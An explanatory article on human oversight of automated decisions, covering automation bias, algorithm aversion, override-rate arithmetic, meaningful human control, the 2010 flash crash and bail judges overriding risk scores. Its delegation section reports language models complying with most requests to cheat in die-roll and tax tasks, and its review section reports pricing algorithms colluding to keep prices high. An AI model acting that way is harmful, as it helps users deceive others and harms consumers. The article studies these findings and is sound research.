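# Human override of AI decisions: how often people overrule machines, and whether they keep control as systems grow more complex

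## What it means to override a machine, defer to it or control it

Human override of AI decisions is the practice of having a person who can reject a machine's recommendation or stop what it is doing. Courts, hospitals, police forces, armies and companies all rely on such people to catch the machine's mistakes. Whether that works depends on three things that are easily confused: how often people reject the machine's advice, whether they are right when they do, and how much control anyone has over the machine as a whole.

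Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system, which detects another aircraft dangerously close by, coordinates with it and swerves to avoid it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that pilots usually have a policy of leaving the manoeuvre to the system in a split-second emergency. The pilot can still overrule it, and there are policies on when to do so, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overruling their own system.

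The manoeuvre is the recommendation, meaning what the machine proposes or would do if nobody intervened. The pilot is the operator, the person who can accept, reject or stop it. Flying against the manoeuvre is an override. Letting it happen is deference, whether or not the pilot checked the other aircraft's position.

A pilot who watches the system swerve and can step in is on the loop. If the system only displayed an instruction to climb and the pilot had to pull back the stick, the pilot would be in the loop. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted or overloaded, because the machine carries on if an operator on the loop does nothing, but can't act without an operator in the loop.

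### Following a machine that is wrong

In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpits noticed that pilots sometimes deferred to equipment that was plainly wrong. They called this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss problems it fails to flag. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributed it to people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

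Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the cockpit's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

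Busy people miss things with or without a computer, so trials like this leave doubt about whether the computer is the cause. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that addressed this doubt, which she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid gave no prompt six times and a wrong prompt six times.

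When the aid gave no prompt, students using it overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%). Students without an aid overlooked 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the prompt was wrong, students followed it 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong prompt a commission error.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, yet they still followed the aid in most of its errors. Blind faith therefore does not explain their behavior very well.

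Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because they gained more on the 88 events where it worked than they lost on the other 12. This complicates any case against automation based on the experiment, since the students with the aid made fewer errors in total even though they made new kinds of error.

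In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member in some sessions and the word "Verify" beside every prompt in others. Neither change reduced omission or commission errors, nor did telling students that they must verify prompts. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

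These aids were simple alarms, and the students could check them against gauges that never failed. Operators of recent AI models rarely have such a dependable check, and studies of these models give mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant in cases where the model had low confidence. Showing them the model's verdict helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing only the evidence the assistant had gathered, alongside search results, helped in the cases the model got right and did no harm in the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found no harm even from its more helpful form of assistance, again on items where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could easily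 be chance. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the screen shows, so one can't assume it is the same as in a 1990s simulator.

### Rejecting a machine that is better

Outside the cockpit, psychologists had long worried about the opposite problem, that people rely on algorithms too little. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that statistical formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than human forecasters. People often still preferred the humans. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave this tendency its name and ran five experiments on one of its causes.

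In the basic version, participants played a university admissions officer. They predicted real business students' percentile ranks among their classmates, and a statistical model built on the same data made its own predictions. During a practice round, some participants saw how the model's predictions turned out, some saw how their own did, some saw both and some saw neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for all ten predictions in the paid round.

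Participants who had seen the model forecast chose it less often, although it beat the human forecasters in all five studies. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passenger numbers. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had watched it do better. Watching a human forecaster err had no such effect on the choice.

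Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason, since people who expect too much of a model are more likely to be disappointed by it. In the airline task, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly.

These experiments are limited as evidence about override. The participants were students and online workers, and they chose one method for all the paid cases before seeing them, whereas a doctor can decide scan by scan. In a follow-up that comes closer to override, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An override button might therefore increase deference by making people willing to use the machine at all.

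People may follow a false fire alarm but abandon a good forecast because of a difference in whether they see the errors. The forecasters got the true result after every practice case. The students in the simulator had to attend to a joystick, and no prompt told them what they had missed. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. If that is right, people should defer most where feedback is slow or never comes, which is also where errors are hardest to catch.

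### Why an override rate says little

The override rate is the share of recommendations that operators reject. Organisations can measure it easily, but some arithmetic shows that a low rate is not reliable evidence of rubber-stamping, nor a high rate of healthy independence or stubbornness.

Take decisions with only two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *d* the share of its wrong recommendations that the operator overrides, and *f* the share of its right ones that the operator overrides. With two answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives a right decision, and overriding a right one always spoils it. The decisions that end up right are the right recommendations left alone plus the wrong ones overridden:

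final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

An operator who never overrides simply gets *a*. Overriding therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* is larger than *af*, which is the same as

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be right. The override rate, *af* + (1 − *a*)*d*, combines good and bad overrides, so it cannot show which kind the operator is making.

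Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them.

| What the operator does | Override rate | Right decisions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 900 | 90% |
| Overrides exactly the 100 errors | 10% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 10% | 820 | 82% |
| Overrides 100 right recommendations | 10% | 800 | 80% |

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A person who overrides 100 at random will, on average, correct 10 errors and spoil 90 good recommendations. A 10% override rate could therefore come from someone who overrode only the wrong recommendations, or from someone who did worse than a person who accepted them all without looking at the cases.

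The condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. At 90% accuracy, *d* has to be more than nine times *f*, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times *f*. A 99% accurate tool makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, so an operator who catches five of them but overturns six of the 990 correct recommendations does net harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops whose organisers told participants that institutions only use systems that are very good at their task, which makes the errors very hard for an overseer to detect. The organisers also said that people cannot improve on such systems' accuracy, which is too sweeping. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court rulings against parties who never answered the claim. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked,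 but reviewers who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes and did at least as well as it did on most requirements.

The students in Skitka's first experiment fail the test, because they would have got roughly three more of the prompted events right if they had obeyed the aid every time. The aid gave them 94 prompts. On average, they failed to act correctly on about five correct prompts and resisted about two wrong ones, although some of the five failures were probably slips rather than decisions.

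The formula treats every error as equally bad, which is often false in medicine or war. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much damage as overriding a right one, then at 99% accuracy *d* need only exceed 9.9 times *f*. When a decision has more than two possible answers, the required ratio of *d* to *f* rises, because an operator can reject a wrong recommendation and replace it with another wrong one.

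Even *d* and *f* do not show whether the machine changed anyone's mind. A radiologist who had already seen the fracture agrees with the tool without having relied on it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the person's judgement before the advice, the advice and the final decision. It defines corrective overriding as keeping a correct judgement despite wrong advice, and detrimental overriding as keeping a wrong judgement despite correct advice. A log that records only whether recommendations were accepted or rejected counts both simply as overrides.

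They applied the scheme to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the effect of the advice varied widely between tasks. For MRI scans, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong judgement despite correct advice were about seven times the odds of switching to the right answer. This looks a lot like algorithm aversion among professionals.

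High agreement can make human oversight look better than it is, too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, points out that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well without telling good advice from bad. Such a person adds nothing as a safeguard, but this will not show in the results until the system gets worse.

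### Overruling one decision and controlling the system

Overriding and deferring both concern one recommendation at a time. Controlling a system also includes setting its purpose and limits, changing it if it works badly, and shutting it down. The pilot can override a single manoeuvre without having any say in how the avoidance software works. The engineers who wrote the software decide that, and they are not in the cockpit when it recommends a manoeuvre.

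The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed one from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these requirements to the person and the machine together when a machine is part of that process. They call the two resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and regard both as necessary for meaningful human control.

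Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets this condition if it would have behaved differently, and in the right way, had the facts or the reasons been different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. High accuracy on familiar cases, the *a* of the formula, therefore does not prove that a system meets this condition.

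Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design, program, deploy or operate the system, to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also show how tracing can fail without any bad intent. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overrate what it can do, so no one meets both conditions.

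The reasons that a system tracks can be those of designers or legislators, not only the operator's. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane, even with nobody at the wheel making decisions. Meaningful control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and gets the result he wanted has meaningful control but is still guilty.

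People who want a human decision shortly before every attack deny that control can work at such a distance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that distance is no obstacle in principle, but they doubt that commanders today understand the machines well enough for it to work in practice. They also accept that their theory leaves a lot to settle case by case, including whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Tracking and tracing therefore work better as requirements for designers than as something an auditor could measure.

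### What an operator needs

Having a person in the loop does not satisfy either condition by itself. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. To be able to override a machine in practice, an operator needs information, time, skill, authority and a working means to intervene.

To check a recommendation, a person needs information beyond the recommendation itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for showing the system's confidence, the factors that drove its output and its known limits at the moment of decision. Even with perfect information, a person may not have enough time to use it. The standing policy of deferring to the collision avoidance system makes sense because a pilot with a few seconds cannot do the checking that a good override would require.

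Skill here means knowing both how to do the task and how the machine tends to fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the machine is known to be wrong. This fits Skitka's finding that explaining the errors helped, while telling people to verify did not. People also lose skills when they leave the work to a machine. Aviation Today warned in 2000 that automation might be deskilling pilots in this way, a worry that goes back at least to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" of 1983.

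Authority depends partly on formal permission, which some laws now require organisations to give. But an operator who has permission may still be penalised for using it. If the employer counts cases closed per hour, every override takes time to justify and makes the operator look slow, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that overriding must not harm the operator's career.

The means to intervene has to work in the conditions where the operator will need it, and operators often cannot check this themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that before taking charge, a pilot has a duty to check that the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do, or to have someone inspect it for him. But he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot redo. If they have failed him and he is locked into a manoeuvre he can see is wrong, the responsibility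 shifts to them. On this view, designers owe operators an override they can test before an emergency.

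## Machine behaviour: the research programme of Rahwan and colleagues

Operators can prepare to override a machine only if someone has a fair idea of what it will do. Engineers usually try to work this out from the design. In *Machine behaviour*, a review in *Nature*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed that scientists should also study machines as biologists study animals, by observing and testing what they do in their surroundings. Iyad Rahwan worked at the MIT Media Lab and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. His 22 co-authors included economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists, some of them at Microsoft, Facebook and Google.

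Rahwan and colleagues define machine behaviour as the empirical study of what machines do in their environment, including among people, rather than how engineers designed them. The field covers any algorithm that makes decisions, however simple.

### Why the code is not enough

Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons for a new field of machine behaviour. Algorithms are already widely used to rank news, price goods, decide loans and guide police patrols. They are also complex and opaque. Their wide use and complexity together make their effects on society hard to predict.

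The claim about opacity matters most for control. A model may take only a few lines of code to set up and train, but the result can be so complicated that even its makers struggle to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. Companies also tend to keep their code and data secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs.

But Rahwan and colleagues go further and argue that even someone who has the source code may be unable to predict the output well, partly because the output depends on things outside the code. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet side street to avoid a jam. If too many drivers get the same advice, the side street can fill up too, so an engineer who knew every line of the program could still not know how long the journey would take.

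This claim is about what people can predict in practice. Rahwan, Manuel Alfonseca and others later used computability theory to make a much stronger argument about whether anyone could contain a superintelligent machine, but the 2019 review does not depend on that argument.

Rahwan and colleagues also object that the people who study machines are mostly the people who build them, and mostly measure performance on benchmarks. A benchmark can measure a tool's accuracy, but not how an operator will respond to its recommendations. They want researchers to study effects on people using the methods of the behavioural sciences, such as randomised experiments and population statistics.

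### Four questions about a bail algorithm

Rahwan and colleagues took their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. A complete explanation of any behaviour, such as a bird's song, must answer all four of Tinbergen's questions: what mechanism produces it, how the individual developed it, what function it serves, and how it evolved.

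Rahwan and colleagues briefly mention software that scores the risk of reoffending in parole decisions. Their framework is easier to follow using the example of a bail court, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose a program gives the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.

To study the mechanism, a researcher could give the program invented defendants who differ only in age and measure how much the score changes. Development concerns how the program came to score people this way, which depends largely on the past cases its developers used. A score built on one city's records might be inaccurate in a rural county. Rahwan and colleagues raise a similar question about how a parole score would behave on people unlike those in its training data.

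Function concerns what the score does for those who adopt it. A court might want shorter hearings or fewer people in jail, or judges might want a way to justify their decision if a released defendant commits a crime. Courts with different aims will buy different programs, and developers will copy the ones that sell. Evolution concerns the longer history of these programs. A program may count prior arrests simply because an earlier program did, and that program may have counted them because arrests were easy to find in the files.

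Researchers can ask these questions at three scales. The first is the individual program. At the collective scale, machines affect one another. For example, policing software might send more patrols to one neighbourhood, where they would make more arrests, and the bail program would then raise the scores of people who live there. Testing either program alone would not reveal this effect.

The third scale is the hybrid system of people and machines, where overrides happen. Other researchers have measured how real judges use risk scores, which nobody could have worked out from the software. Judges also influence the machine. A defendant kept in jail cannot miss court, so the judge's decisions shape the records that developers use to build the next version. Rahwan and colleagues say researchers urgently need to study such feedback loops outside the laboratory.

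The review is a research agenda. Rahwan and colleagues mention a "fear of potential loss of human oversight over intelligent machines", but they ran no experiment on it and measured no override rates. Much of their discussion of hybrid systems consists of questions. The paper is a good reason to measure whether people keep control, but it is not evidence that they are losing it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

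Their examples of the collective scale include financial markets, where programs respond to each other faster than any human trader can. They cite flash crashes as clearly unintended results of trading algorithms.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4%. They then fell a further 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report by the US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. The report traces the trigger to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only electronically.

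At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report as saying that the investor used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price fell.

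Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts net. They could not absorb 75,000, so they sold contracts on, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded about 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

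The official report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. It was dangerous combined with the 9% rule because the selling program set its pace by trading volume, and volume no longer showed that anyone wanted to keep the contracts. Under that rule, the program would sell about 2,400 more contracts for every 27,000 traded.

The price fell by over 5% in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27. A second later, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

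Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days, second by second, and found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices had not changed. If that is right, someone could have watched their programs all week without seeing a crash coming, because the difference that afternoon was the size of the sale the programs were reacting to.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped the fall, or at least coincided with its end. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and in a falling market each of these orders can set off the next. If such a chain was about to move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, the exchange's software stopped all E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The software then restarted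 trading with an auction, as it did every morning.

The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) notes that the pause began at 2:45:28, exactly when the E-mini reached its low for the day. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

The exchange could stop everyone at the same moment, which no trader could do, and let buy orders build up before anyone had to trade. A trader who distrusted the prices could switch off their own program, but the others would keep running and the market would lose a possible buyer. Buying instead meant betting against a sale far larger than most firms could absorb. The fund's selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW, so the recovery did not depend on its operator stopping it.

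People at the exchange had chosen the pause's six-point trigger and five-second length beforehand. Nobody decided at 2:45:28 to stop the market, so the pause was not an override. It looks more like the control at a distance that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend.

It is harder to say how much the pause helped, because 6 May 2010 is a single case and selling might have dried up anyway. In slides that the SEC (2010) published that month, the regulators date the rebound from the pause. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders bring in the orders the market needed, though CME is not a neutral judge of its own safeguard. The recovery was also incomplete at first. FIA, a futures industry body, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that there were far fewer orders than before.

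The safeguard also covered only the E-mini. Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but worried that five seconds could be too short if big news broke.

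### Groups of people and machines

The trading programs of 2010 were not AI in the current sense, and the rule that did so much damage was simple enough to state in one sentence. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that even simple, unintelligent machines can produce unintended results when there are many of them and each depends on the others. Their review extends the machine behaviour approach, and one of the co-authors works at the Max Planck centre with which Rahwan was affiliated.

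One of their examples, pricing algorithms, is particularly hard to address through human override. In simulations, these algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In laboratory markets, they also encouraged collusion when they traded alongside people. Many firms use pricing software only to advise a manager, who can reject any price. But a manager could review every price carefully and see no reason to override, because each price may look sensible for that firm and the harm comes from the combined effect of all the firms' prices.

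Machines don't always make groups harder to steer. In one set of experiments, people coordinating their choices across a network found a solution faster when slightly random bots were added, even when they knew the bots were there. In a different game, bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose the examples in their review to illustrate an idea and did not search the literature systematically, so the review can't show which kind of result is more common.

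### Delegation and dishonesty

Rahwan's group has also studied what people ask machines to do, which matters because an operator will not prevent harm that they want. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported, so reporting a six each time paid 60 cents. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four ways of reporting:

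| How the person reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Entered the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each face of the die, which a program followed | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train a program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could report for themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty was close to the figures in the table.

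Köbis and colleagues think the difference comes from deniability. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without ever stating a lie, but writing a rule means spelling out that a one becomes a six. Deniability probably doesn't explain everything, since even the explicit rules reduced honesty, which the researchers had not expected.

The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, whereas one of the three training sets did, so a person who moved the dial one notch from the honest setting counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

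They then moved to large language models, which take instructions in ordinary words. In the die-roll version, 390 people wrote one instruction for a human and another for a machine, and 975 other people and the model GPT-4 carried them out. By their writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

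A follow-up replaced the die with a tax return. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they intended machines to cheat slightly more than human helpers, with machines declaring 82.9% of income on average and human helpers 85.0%.

The larger difference was in how often people and language models followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25–40% of these instructions, although they earned more for doing what the writer wanted. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

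A subordinate who refuses a dishonest order is a check on the person giving it, and organisations have this check without designing it. Replacing the subordinate with a machine can remove this check even if a human still approves everything the machine does, because that human may be the one who wanted to cheat.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating on the die, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. A general reminder about honesty made GPT-4 refuse most of these requests. The other three usually kept complying unless the warning flatly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's message. Such a warning is not very practical, because a user who wants to cheat won't add it, and a company would have to write a new one for every task.

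The researchers ran these warning tests in January 2025 on models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have since replaced those, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The findings about rules, examples and dials should stay valid longer, because those experiments used simple programs and measured what people chose.

The stakes were small. Participants gave one instruction for all ten rolls instead of approving each report, so these experiments don't measure an override rate either. The direction of the effect may also depend on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

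### Objections to studying machines from outside

One worry about this programme is that observing a machine's behaviour cannot replace understanding how it works. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background would have passed many tests on ordinary photographs. Someone who could see which parts of the picture it used would have found the problem at once.

Rahwan and colleagues include a machine's internal mechanism among their four questions, call for more work on making models interpretable, and point out that scientists can take an AI system apart more easily than most animals. They also want researchers to test machines in varied environments. A few pictures of huskies in snow would also have revealed the classifier's flaw, but only if somebody had thought of snow, so knowledge of the mechanism has a real advantage here.

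The advantage is smaller for groups of machines. The selling program's rule was easy to understand, but its effect depended on other firms' programs. An engineer at the fund could have understood its software completely and still not foreseen the crash.

Outside researchers who test a platform with invented users may break its terms of service, and Rahwan and colleagues warned in 2019 that it was unclear whether such a breach could bring civil or criminal penalties in the United States. Experiments on live systems can also harm ordinary users.

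Another objection is that calling machines "a new class of actors", as the review does, makes it easier to blame them. Rahwan and colleagues reply that if a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is responsible, but studying how dogs behave is still useful. Studying a machine's behaviour likewise does not make the machine morally responsible, and they hold that its human stakeholders ultimately answer for the harm it does.

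Holding the owner responsible works well for one dog with one owner, but the trading algorithms in the flash crash had many owners. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. The delegation experiments raise another difficulty, because a person who only turned a dial can claim not to have known what the machine would do. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make this excuse easy and always leaving people the option of doing the task themselves. In both the die-roll and the tax experiments with language models, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves next time.

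## Bail judges and risk scores

Bail courts like the invented one in the last section exist across the United States, and economists and statisticians have studied them unusually closely. Before trial, the judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, require a deposit of money, or order detention. The decision rests mainly on a prediction of how the defendant will behave. It should not be a punishment, because the court has not yet convicted the defendant.

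### What the judge sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The software added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases, those with a new-arrest score of 6. In the rest, it recommended release, usually with check-ins by phone or in person.

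The report also listed facts that the scores ignore, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from the pretrial services officer. The main argument for letting judges override the scores is that judges can consider such facts. But the judges had little time to do so. They usually read the report and decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail.

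The scores are simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that most risk tools in criminal justice still use older statistical methods. The only working example of more advanced machine learning they could find was at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools. When comparing a random defendant who went on to misbehave with a random one who didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The tools therefore make many errors that a judge with useful extra information could correct.

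### Why overrides are hard to grade

When a judge jails a defendant the software recommended releasing, nobody can tell whether the override was right, because nobody finds out whether the defendant would have skipped court or committed a crime if released. If the judge instead releases someone against the software's advice, people can see whether the defendant does either.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Because of it, they can't simply apply the accuracy formula for overrides to court files. Angelova and colleagues calculated that 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm if they assumed every jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and 0% if they assumed none would have.

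The problem also affects judges. A judge may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by someone they released, but will never hear that jailing a harmless person was a mistake.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges with a machine learning model by simulating which defendants the model would have released. The model builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Angelova and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such an algorithm can do substantially better than a judge working alone. But courts that adopt a risk score generally keep the judge, so they need to know whether a judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation and can reject it does better than the algorithm alone.

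### How Angelova and colleagues graded the judges

Judges in the city differed a lot in leniency, releasing anywhere from about 70% to over 95% of defendants. A judge might override the software only because she accepts more risk than its designers did, which is a difference of policy and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

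effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 13 of those 80 misbehave. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those would have misbehaved, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

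The judge jailed some of the algorithm's 80, a problem the researchers get round by using the court's rota. The court ran day and night with judges taking turns, so once the researchers allowed for the shift, which judge a defendant got was close to chance, and each judge saw a similar mix of people.

The researchers first take everyone whose score falls below some cut-off and calculate, for each judge, what share she released and what share of those released misbehaved. A few judges released almost everyone in the group, so their results nearly show what would happen if nobody in it went to jail. The researchers then draw a line through all the judges' results and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. For the whole set of defendants, the estimate is 14.7%.

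They then repeat the exercise at other cut-offs to get an algorithmic benchmark for each judge at her own release rate. They subtract this benchmark from her defendants' actual misconduct rate and correct for luck, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad.

### What they found

The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the software rarely recommended detention, the judges as a group still released about as many people as it would have, though not all the same people. Per 100 defendants, they detained roughly 10 whom the software would have released and released roughly 9 whom it would have detained.

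Some of the harsh overrides may not have been deliberate. The researchers count defendants who could not pay bail as detained, so the data would show an override of a release recommendation even if the judge had expected the defendant to pay and go home.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. By the same estimates, nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

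The comparison with chance is uncertain because it depends heavily on where the line meets 100% release. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if everyone were released, but 15.9% of those the judges released did so. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges were jailing the safer people, which would be surprising. If the true rate for releasing everyone were 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, about 21% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved and the judges would look sensible on average. The "nearly 70%" accordingly has a standard error of 14 points.

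The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. The estimated share has a standard error of 6 points, and it was still at least 87% under a more cautious method that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge. Counting only missed court dates or only new crimes gave similar results, as did weighting offences by their cost to society. The share was 95% when judges were compared with a model of the type Kleinberg and colleagues used.

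### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar scores, so override rates alone could not have distinguished the two groups. Years of experience and political affiliation didn't distinguish them either, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

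The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information outside the score. The weaker judges gave a lot of weight to a missing phone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little weight to the officer's warnings about aggravating factors, which predicted more. In a survey, they also attached more importance to demographic facts such as race. The better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

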